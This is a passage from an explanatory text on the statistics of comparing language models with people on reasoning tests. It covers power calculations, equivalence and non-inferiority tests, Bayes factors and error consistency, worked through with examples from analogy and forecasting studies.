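Collecting more answers from the model reduces only the model's part of the standard error. With 196 participants, the human average has a standard error of about 2.3 points no matter how many problems the model answers, so the study cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than 6.3 points.

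The table shows about how many participants a study needs for 80% power if each person answers six problems. The last column gives the cost of paying each participant $3, as Webb and colleagues did, and leaves out the recruitment website's charges.

| True gap to detect | People needed if the model answers 600 problems | If it answers 6,000 | If it answers an unlimited number | Lowest possible payment to participants |
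|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 115 | 81 | 79 | $240 |
| 5 points | No number is enough | 360 | 314 | $940 |
| 3 points | No number is enough | 1,340 | 870 | $2,600 |
| 2 points | No number is enough | 9,100 | 1,960 | $5,900 |

Some cells have no solution because the standard error of the model's average is too large by itself. With 600 problems it is 2.0 points, but detecting a 5-point gap requires a standard error of at most 1.8 points for the whole difference.

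Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many people, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Webb and colleagues paid their 196 participants $588 in total. Detecting a 1-point gap would take at least 7,800 participants, which would cost about $23,500 at that rate.

### More people or more problems each

Researchers with a fixed budget can recruit more people or ask each person more questions. Webb and colleagues paid $3 for six letter-string problems, and Lewis and Mitchell paid $7 for 14, so both paid 50 cents an answer. If these payments were the only cost, recruiting more people and asking each one question would always be better, because answers from the same person are correlated.

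However, every new participant also has to read the instructions, work through an example and pass an attention check. Suppose this accounts for $1 of the $3 payment and each problem costs 33 cents. The table shows what $588 would then buy if the intraclass correlation is still 0.3.

| Problems per person | People | Total answers | Standard error of the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | 441 | 2.3 |
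| 3 | 294 | 882 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 196 | 1,176 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 104 | 1,456 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 57 | 1,596 | 3.7 |

The last row matches the 2023 letter-string study, in which 57 students attempted 28 problems each. That design produces the most answers but the least precise average.

A formula gives the best number of problems per person:

√[(fixed cost per person / cost per problem) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

In this example, the best number of problems per participant is √(3 × 0.7/0.3), or about 2.6. If ρ were 0.1, it would be about 5. The standard error changes little between one and six problems, so researchers can choose within that range for other reasons. With six, each participant can answer one problem of every type, as in the shuffled-alphabet study, so the mix of types is the same for everyone and doesn't add to the variation between people.

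### More distinct problems

Neither option helps much when the study has too few different problems. To find out whether rewriting hurt GPT-4 more than people, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct answers to the 18 story analogies so that they no longer followed the original story sentence by sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, from 31 out of 36 to 26 out of 36, and people's fell by 8 points, from 564 out of 720 to 503 out of 720.

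The difference between the two drops is about 5 points, with a standard error of 9.7 even if we treat every answer as independent. The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 27 points. Lewis and Mitchell paid their 240 participants $6 each plus $1 per correct answer, or about $2,500 in total. Doubling the number of participants would lower the standard error only from 9.7 to 9.6, because GPT-4's 72 answers contribute about 94% of the variance. The study needed more stories, because asking GPT-4 the same questions again at temperature zero would add almost no information.

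A program can easily generate new letter strings, but someone has to write each story. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the human answers to the same 18 stories, lists the small number of stories as a limitation and suggests taking more from older psychology experiments. People's scores on individual stories from those experiments may no longer be available, so researchers may have to rerun the experiments. Lewis and Mitchell mention a newer benchmark with more than 1,000 similar story problems.

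### Miller's formula for two models

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, A and B, that answer the same questions. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the number of questions is

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' long-run success rates varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K is the number of times each model answers each question.

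In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 970 questions. This assumes that ω² is 1/9 and that sampling the models' answers adds no random variation to their scores, which is possible only when researchers can directly read the probability that each model answers correctly.

The value of 1/9 for ω² seems to be a mistake. Miller assumes that both models' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Each then has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With that value, the formula gives about 730 questions.

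Most reasoning tests need many more, because researchers score each answer right or wrong. In Miller's example, the variance due to chance in one such answer averages 1/6.

| How the two models answer | Variance per question | Questions needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers read off the probabilities | 1/12 | 730 |
| Ten answers per question from each model | 7/60 | 1,020 |
| One answer per question from each model | 5/12 | 3,630 |

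A study with one answer per question and only 970 questions could reliably detect a gap of about 6 points, not 3.

### What changes when one side is people

Miller's formula needs an extra term when people replace one of the models, because people differ in ability. If N participants answer m problems each, and the model answers each of the n problems K times, the variance of the gap is

(ω² + σ_model²/K)/n + σ_people²/(N × m) + τ²/N

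where τ² is the variance in ability between participants. Only the first part shrinks when researchers add problems without adding people. Asking each participant more questions shrinks the second part. Only recruiting more participants reduces the third.

In the shuffled-alphabet example, the third part alone gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Even if all 196 people answered an unlimited number of problems, the smallest detectable gap would be 5.4 points. Detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes about 3,630 questions, but detecting one between a model and people takes at least 870 people when each answers six problems. Researchers cannot make up for having few people by giving each a very long test. Webb and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for six problems, and at that pace 970 problems would take one person up to 27 hours.

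### Tools for planning a comparison

Researchers have known for years that test sets for language software are often too small. Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard ones had too little statistical power to detect the gains that papers claimed. The software they studied is now obsolete, but newer models' scores on small tests are no more precise.

Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a free Python library that calculates confidence intervals, paired tests and power from a table of answers. A researcher enters the gap to detect, and the library returns the number of questions needed for 80% power. It treats the two models' answers as independent, and on that assumption about 4,100 questions are needed to detect a difference between scores of 60% and 63%. It can also run a simulation in which some of the same questions are hard for both models. Chandrahas warns that the simulation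 is a simplification and that its results are only indicative.

The library is designed to compare models with each other. Its table has columns for the question, model, score, category and repeat number, but none for the participant. If researchers entered human answers as if they came from one more model, the resulting sample size would ignore differences between people and would usually be too small.

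Chandrahas also used the library to reanalyse a published table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. Each would have been significant without the correction, with a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03. He had only the overall accuracies, so he could not compare the models question by question, which would have been more sensitive.

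Researchers who plan many comparisons need larger samples. With 36 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0014 and raises the multiplier in the minimum detectable difference from 2.80 to 4.04. The number of questions needed is proportional to the square of this multiplier, so it roughly doubles.

### Eighteen stories

A small test can leave it unclear whether a model does better than chance. On the far analogies, GPT-3 made 36 comparisons, two for each of the 18 stories, and did not do significantly better than 50% (P = 0.065).

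A solver who guesses with 50% accuracy on 36 problems gets 18 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3. The chance of getting at least 24 right is 3.26%. The test counts equally extreme results in either direction, so the p-value for 24 right answers is 6.5%, as published. For 25 right answers, it is 2.9%, so one more right answer would have made the result significant at the 5% level.

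If GPT-3's true accuracy on stories of this kind were the 67% it scored, it would get 25 or more right in about 44% of such tests, so the study was more likely than not to miss an ability of that size. About 70 independent comparisons would have given 80% power.

Results from the two orders of the same story are probably not independent. In the extreme case where both orders always gave the same result, the test would contain only 18 independent results. Significance would then require a score of at least 14 out of 18, and power at 67% accuracy would fall to 23%.

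Dependence between the orders can also reduce the variation in scores. A model that always picked the first story would score exactly 18 out of 36 every time. GPT-4 did better when the right story came first, so GPT-3 plausibly has a similar preference. Because of such preferences, the binomial test, which assumes 36 independent coin tosses, is only a rough guide.

Webb and colleagues used a baseline of 50% to be conservative. Solvers could pick the first story, the second story, or answer that both were equally analogous, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Against a baseline of one third, 24 right answers out of 36 would have a p-value below 0.0001. Few solvers would choose the third option as often as the others, so the true baseline is probably between a third and a half.

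### The replication with Mixtral

In their replication with Mixtral-8x7B for the Institute for Replication, De Varda and colleagues kept the original matrices and letter strings and enlarged only the set of stories. This was the right choice because the stories were by far the smallest set.

They changed the model as well as the number of problems, so their success on the stories does not show that more stories would have made GPT-3's result on the far analogies significant.

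Mixtral did not surpass people on the letter strings, but the human sample limits what this comparison can show. The original study had 57 students, who answered 24 ordinary letter strings each, and 1,200 answers from the model. With these sample sizes, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and accuracies near 60%, the minimum detectable difference is about 11 percentage points. If De Varda and colleagues compared Mixtral with the same students, they could have missed a lead of several points but would probably have detected a large one.

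### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study had, assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. This post hoc or observed power adds no information beyond the p-value. Both depend on how many standard errors the observed difference is from zero, so each p-value corresponds to one value of power.

| P-value | Power calculated from the observed gap |
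|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.065 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.92 | 5% |

A result exactly at the significance threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and a non-significant result always has less. Low observed power cannot explain why a result was not significant, since every non-significant result has it. The shuffled-alphabet comparison had a p-value of 0.92, which gives an observed power of 5%, the lowest possible value, whether the study had 20 participants or 20,000.

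The 44% for GPT-3's far analogies is also an observed power, because it is calculated from GPT-3's observed accuracy. It differs slightly from the 45% in the table because it uses exact binomial probabilities. It is useful for planning a repeat of the experiment, but it adds no evidence about GPT-3 beyond the original result.

A power calculation is informative when the assumed difference doesn't come from the result being tested. In Lewis and Mitchell's later study, people solved 78% of the far analogies. If GPT-3 had been equally accurate, the test with 36 comparisons would have had a 92% chance of showing that it did better than a coin toss, assuming independent answers. Researchers could have made a similar calculation before the experiment, using the smallest difference they cared about or the results of an earlier study.

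## What a non-significant difference shows

Webb and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 with code execution solved the shuffled-alphabet problems at a "roughly human level" because its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (P = 0.92). A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference large enough to matter, or that there is one but the study was too small, or the scores too variable, to detect it. We cannot tell which from the p-value.

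### What P = 0.92 means

A high p-value is only weak evidence that people and the model are equally good. P = 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance that they are, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that they are. If people and the model had the same accuracy, every p-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so 8% of studies would give 0.92 or more. Studies would also sometimes give such a value if the accuracies differed. The table shows how often, using the standard errors estimated earlier for the shuffled-alphabet study (5.0 points if the model answered 120 problems and 3.0 if it answered 600).

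| True gap | Chance of P ≥ 0.92 with 120 problems | With 600 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 points | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 points | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 points | 1.1% | 0.03% |

The probability that the true gap is 0 depends on these figures and on how likely a gap of 0 seemed before the study. Suppose the true gap had to be either 0 or 5 points, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. With 120 problems, the result would raise the probability of a 0-point gap from 50% to 62%, because 8.0/(8.0 + 4.9) = 0.62. With 600 problems, the probability would rise to 80%.

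A real difference is more likely to be non-significant in a small study. If 20 people answered six problems each and the model answered 20 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 percentage points. If the model were truly 10 points worse than people, the difference would be non-significant in 88% of studies of that size. With 196 people and 600 problems for the model, it would be non-significant in 9%. A researcher who treats a non-significant difference as parity is therefore more likely to conclude that the model matches people with less data.

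### The interval for the difference

A confidence interval for the difference shows which gaps the data can rule out. On the preprint's one-step problems, people solved about 71% and GPT-4 with code execution solved 40 of 60, or 67% (p = 0.496). If the intraclass correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval runs from the model being 17 points worse than people to 9 points better. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes gaps that most readers would consider large.

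We have to estimate the interval for the 2025 article. We can use the preprint's human scores to infer the model's accuracy and the number of problems it answered. If people solved 721 of 1,176 problems, a simple test gives P = 0.92 when the model solves 73 of 120. The model would then have made 47 errors, and 18 of 47 is 38%, the share of errors that the article attributes to a valid alternative rule. No score out of 600 gives P = 0.92. The model therefore probably answered 120 problems, although a regression with other predictors could shift these counts slightly.

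On that reading, the observed gap was half a point, with a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The data are consistent with equal accuracy and with a model that solves 51% of the problems when people solve 61%.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts by assuming that people and the model differ by an important amount, and the data have to show otherwise. The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

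1. Before seeing the data, choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap to be considered unimportant. Call it Δ.
2. State two null hypotheses. One is that the model is worse than people by Δ or more. The other is that it is better than people by Δ or more.
3. Test each hypothesis separately at the 0.05 level. If d is the observed gap (model minus people) and SE is its standard error, (d + Δ)/SE must be above 1.645 and (d − Δ)/SE must be below −1.645.
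4. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses. The larger of the two p-values is the result of the test.

A small p-value in this test is evidence for parity within the margin, whereas in the ordinary test it is evidence against equality.

The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at one end. The true gap can't be above +Δ and below −Δ at the same time, so the chance of a false claim of equivalence is at most 5%.

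Suppose the observed difference in the shuffled-alphabet study had been exactly zero.

| | Model answers 120 problems | Model answers 600 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 90% interval | ±8.2 points | ±5.0 points |
| Equivalence p-value, margin of 10 points | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Equivalence p-value, margin of 5 points | 0.16 | 0.049 |

With 120 problems, the data would support parity within 10 points but not within 5. With 600 problems, they would barely support parity within 5, and only because the example assumes an observed difference of exactly zero. If the observed difference were 0.3 points (P = 0.92 with this standard error), one end of the interval would move to 5.3 points, and the test for parity within 5 points would fail.

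A study planned around a non-significant result can be much too small to show equivalence. If people and the model were truly equal, the design with 600 problems would show equivalence within a 5-point margin only 1% of the time, because almost any chance gap would extend the interval beyond the margin. With a 10-point margin, it would do so about 90% of the time. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points would require about 400 people and 6,000 model problems.

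An equivalence test can also be inconclusive. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* describes an audit of how researchers measure language models' confidence in their answers. The audit fixed its margins in advance and compared pairs of measurement conditions on the same questions. Using only the few most probable next words that a model's provider reveals changed a measure of calibration by at most 0.00006, far inside the margin of 0.02, so the two conditions were equivalent. Three other comparisons, on 198 science questions, were all inconclusive. In one of them the interval excluded zero, so there was probably a difference, but it was unclear whether it was large enough to matter.

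### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends on the margin, the largest gap that counts as unimportant, which researchers choose by judgment. They have to choose it before seeing the data, because a researcher who sees an interval of ±8.2 points can always declare gaps below 9 unimportant. When a study did not set a margin, readers can find the smallest one the data would support by taking the end of the 90% interval that is further from zero. For the preprint's one-step problems, it is about 15 points.

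One way to justify a margin is to base it on the purpose of the claim. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the shuffled-alphabet problems, about 40 points fewer than people. If the claim is that code execution removes most of that deficit, a margin of 10 points is reasonable, because a model within 10 points of people has closed at least three-quarters of the gap. For a claim that the model could replace people in some task, the margin should depend on the consequences of the extra errors.

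Differences between groups of people can also guide the choice of margin. In Musker and colleagues' study, students scored 10 to 20 points higher than online volunteers in most conditions. With a margin of 3 points, an equivalence test between two ordinary groups of people would often fail. But a margin of 20 points would be too generous, since a model could then score as low as the weakest group and still count as equal to the strongest.

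The same number of percentage points also means different things at different levels of accuracy. A model 10 points below people makes 25% more errors than they do if they solve 60% of the problems, and three times as many if they solve 95%. Near 100%, a margin for the error rate or the odds ratio makes more sense than one in percentage points.

### Replacing one person with a model

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, applied TOST to language models that label data. They took a group of people who had labelled the same items, replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and calculated how much the group's agreement changed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance.

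The margin was based on ordinary human variation. It was the difference in alpha between two separate human groups, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. A model passes if it changes the group's agreement by less than this margin.

| | Film ratings (MovieLens) | Truth of political statements (PolitiFact) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
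| Alpha with one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Equivalence p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements, although alpha hardly changed in either case. He and colleagues attribute this to small margins and greater variability. The PolitiFact margin varied by about 0.030 between repetitions of the analysis, almost as much as its average, so in some repetitions it was probably close to zero and nearly impossible to meet.

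That margin is also too wide to rule out random labels. They lowered alpha on PolitiFact by 0.008, less than a quarter of the margin, so a sufficiently large study would certify random labelling as equivalent to a person. The drop was small because one person among 43 has little influence on the agreement of the whole group, and He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of a replacement shrinks as the group grows. A margin should be much smaller than the drop in alpha that a useless substitute would cause. On films, random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, more than the margin of 0.025, so the test could at least distinguish the model from random labelling.

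The p-values are probably too small. He and colleagues estimated the variability of alpha with 300 bootstrap samples, then used the number of samples in the formula for the standard error, as if each were new data. The spread of the bootstrap results already estimates the standard error. Dividing it further lets a researcher get a smaller p-value by drawing more bootstrap samples, and on the film data the p-values did tend to fall as the number of samples rose. A sounder method would calculate the change in alpha within each bootstrap sample and check whether the middle 90% of those changes lie inside the margin.

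### "Not worse than people"

Many claims about models need only one of the two tests. To show that a model is at least about as good as people, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which only has to reject the hypothesis that the model is worse by Δ or more. The lower end of the 90% interval has to be above −Δ, and the upper end can be anywhere. Medical researchers use such tests for new treatments that are cheaper or safer than existing ones and only need to work about as well. They often apply a stricter threshold of 0.025.

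The difference between equivalence and non-inferiority tests matters when a model does better than people. On Lewis and Mitchell's original digit matrices, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 71.5%. GPT-4 cannot pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, because it scored 9.5 points higher, but it easily passes a non-inferiority test, which checks only that it is no more than 5 points worse.

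Showing non-inferiority also requires less data than showing full equivalence. In the shuffled-alphabet design, if the model is as good as people, researchers need at least 250 people for an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than 5 points worse, compared with at least 340 for equivalence. Researchers should choose the one-sided test in advance, since choosing it after the model comes out ahead raises the false-positive rate above the stated level.

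### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the data are three times as probable under equality as under a difference, the Bayes factor in favour of equality is 3. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for equality as well as against it. By a common convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong evidence.

The difficulty is that "there is a difference" predicts nothing until someone specifies how large the difference might be. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ points, where τ is roughly the size of gap one would expect. For an observed gap of z standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of equality is then

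√(1 + τ²/SE²) × e^(−z²τ²/(2(τ² + SE²)))

For P = 0.92, z is about 0.1 and the second part is almost 1, so the result depends on how τ compares with the standard error.

| Expected size of gap (τ) | Bayes factor for equality, 120 problems | 600 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 points | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 points | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 points | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The same answers can count as no evidence or as moderate evidence for equality, depending on τ. A large τ favours equality because it gives weight to big gaps that did not occur. A prior with τ = 20 is defensible here, since GPT-4 without code was 40 points below people. But a researcher who expected a small gap would choose a much smaller τ and find almost no evidence either way. Studies should therefore report the Bayes factor for several values of τ.

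Exact equality is also an odd hypothesis, because a person and a program are unlikely to have identical accuracy. A Bayesian analysis can instead estimate the probability that the gap between their accuracies is within a chosen margin. If every gap is equally plausible beforehand and the observed gap is zero, the probability that the true gap is below 5 points is 68% with 120 problems and 90% with 600.

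### Inside the human interval

Published comparisons often use less formal criteria. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The comparison covered 26 combinations of task and language, and each human score came from 20 to 50 items that one or two of the researchers had labelled. The researchers counted a model as significantly different from people if its score fell outside the 95% interval of the human score. The best model's score fell outside that interval in 14 of the 26 cases.

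If a model counts as no different from people whenever its score falls within the human 95% confidence interval, poorer human data make parity easier to achieve. For example, one person rated how similar in meaning 30 pairs of Russian sentences were, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.587 with the reference ratings (95% interval 0.288 to 0.782). The 13 models had correlations from 0.331 to 0.695, so all of them would count as no different from people.

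The rule also leaves out the uncertainty in the model's score, so a difference can be significant under the rule but not in a direct test. In detecting toxic comments, people were right on 73.3% of 45 comments (interval 59.0% to 84.0%) and the best model was right on 86.7%. This difference is significant under the rule, but a direct test gives a p-value of about 0.11 if we treat the two scores as independent. El Assadi and colleagues also picked the best of 13 models after seeing their scores, which favours the models.

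For Russian sentiment, the person was right on 92.5% of 40 texts and the best model on 81.3%. The model's score was inside the human interval (80.1% to 97.4%), so the difference was not significant under the rule. The interval for the difference runs from 3 points in the model's favour to 26 in the person's. El Assadi and colleagues described this result as evidence of human superiority, but the data establish neither superiority nor parity.

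For some tasks, the interval was the range between two annotators' scores. If two people are drawn at random from a population, the population's median lies between their scores only half the time, so this range is closer to a 50% interval than a 95% one.

### Within one standard deviation

Webb and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 did worse when they changed the wording of the letter-string problems. They noted that its accuracy was still within one standard deviation of the human average, and so within the range of human participants.

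This criterion compares the model with the spread of individual scores, and it is much looser than requiring the model to match the average. In a normal distribution, a score one standard deviation below the mean is at the 16th percentile, so a model could do worse than 84% of people and still meet the criterion. If the students averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 25 points, any model scoring between 35% and 85% would qualify.

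Unlike non-significance, the standard-deviation criterion is not easier to meet in a small study, because the standard deviation doesn't change systematically with the number of participants. It is also a fair way to say that a model would not stand out among students, though the model's percentile would convey the same information more precisely.

### Statistical ties

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between professional human forecasters and AI programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question (P = 0.935). Wilson writes that the sample did not give enough evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead, which is more careful than calling the result a statistical tie, as people often do.

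On a yes-or-no question, a team's lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave to the actual outcome to the probability the other team gave. The p-value and the lead imply a standard error of about 3.2 points.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' lead, points per question | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Standard error | 1.8 | 3.2 |
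| 90% interval for the lead | −1.8 to 4.3 | −5.0 to 5.5 |

The spring result is better evidence that the gap is small, although the summer result looks more like a tie, with a smaller lead and a p-value near 1. The spring result supports parity within 4.3 points, while the summer result supports it only within 5.5. A lead of 5.5 points corresponds to the professionals giving a probability of 63% where the programs gave 60%.

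Both intervals exclude the leads of 9 to 20 points that the professionals had in the four contests from late 2024 to mid-2025. The data therefore show that the selected team of programs has nearly caught up, whether or not it has reached exact parity. But a team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and when Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places.

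In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The one-sided p-values for a difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. The 90% interval would extend to about 2.7 standard errors, so the true gap could be 2.5 times the observed one. The institute gave no margin for how large a gap would matter.

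The institute did list caveats, including that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since then. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. A larger sample of questions or an equivalence test would not solve that problem. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

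### What Webb and colleagues' argument needs

P = 0.92 is weak evidence of parity, but this does little to undermine Webb and colleagues' main argument that GPT-4 failed on the shuffled alphabet because it could not count, rather than because it could not reason by analogy.

That argument depends on a large improvement over GPT-4 without code, which the data show. If the model with code execution solved 73 of 120 problems, its accuracy was about 39 percentage points higher than the 21.7% GPT-4 scored without code, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 49 points. GPT-4 used the code only to convert letters into their positions and still had to find and apply the rule. Since guessing almost never produces the right string, even an accuracy of 50% would have shown that the model could solve many of these problems.

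Exact parity would matter for a different claim, such as that GPT-4 with code execution was as good at analogy as a typical adult. "Roughly" fairly describes an observed gap of half a point. The article would have been clearer if it had said that the data are consistent with a gap of up to about 10 points in either direction, and that its argument would still hold with a gap that large.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that writing code to count letters is not a human-like solution, but they argue that people also turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones when they reason by analogy. A comparison of average scores can't show whether the two processes are alike.

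### Equal averages, different errors

Two solvers with the same average can fail on entirely different problems. If a person and a model each solve 60 of 100 problems, they could solve the same 60 or share as few as 20. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree, both right or both wrong, on about 52 problems. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that number. Agreement on 76 problems is halfway from 52 to 100, so the error consistency is 0.5. An equivalence test on the averages that treated the samples as unpaired would give nearly the same result in all these cases.

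An average can conceal differences between problem types, as in the shuffled-alphabet preprint. GPT-4 with code execution solved none of the 20 problems that required fixing a sequence, although its average on the one-step problems was within about 4 points of people's. If people had also failed all the fixing problems, they would have needed to solve 85% of the others to reach their average. Testing parity separately for each problem type would reveal such differences, but with the model attempting ten problems of each type, the 90% interval for each gap is about ±27 points.

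*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a research summary from Nanyang Technological University, reports that language models often match human accuracy in decision-making but don't vary in their choices as people do. It also reports that they react more sharply than people to small changes in the situation. A company that used a model to predict its customers' behaviour could therefore predict the average correctly but misjudge how much customers vary.

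People and models can also make different kinds of errors. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarizes Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string results. People's errors most often followed a valid alternative rule, whereas larger shares of GPT-3's and GPT-4's errors were misapplied rules or simply wrong answers.

Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 with code execution followed such a rule in almost the same share of its errors as people did (38% against 39%). This claim of similarity also needs an interval. If the 38% is 18 of 47 errors, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 53%. Their 2023 paper also compared accuracy across subtypes of problem. The correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was 0.7 for letter strings and 0.39 for digit matrices, with 95% intervals of about 0.50 to 0.83 and 0.05 to 0.65. GPT-3 and the students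 tended to be less accurate on the same kinds of problem, though this pattern was much clearer for letter strings than for matrices.

More recent studies also find similarities between human and model errors. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems about the most plausible explanation for an event. People averaged 78.8% overall, but only 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, compared with 84.6% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved. The correlation between human and model accuracy across problems was 0.668. The paper argues that this is evidence against memorization, since a model that had seen the answers should have solved nearly everything. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that in everyday reasoning, people and models both gave inconsistent answers when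 the same problem appeared in a different form, and different models tended to fail on the same items.

Such correlations show that people and models share some sources of difficulty, which could come from the problems themselves. A long or ambiguous question is harder for almost any solver, however it reasons. People and models can also make similar errors when their average scores differ. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares people with two reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. Both models scored above the estimated human average of 59.9% for a single attempt. On the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models made at least one mistake, all of them tended to err towards rules that were too simple, though this tendency was stronger in some models than in others.
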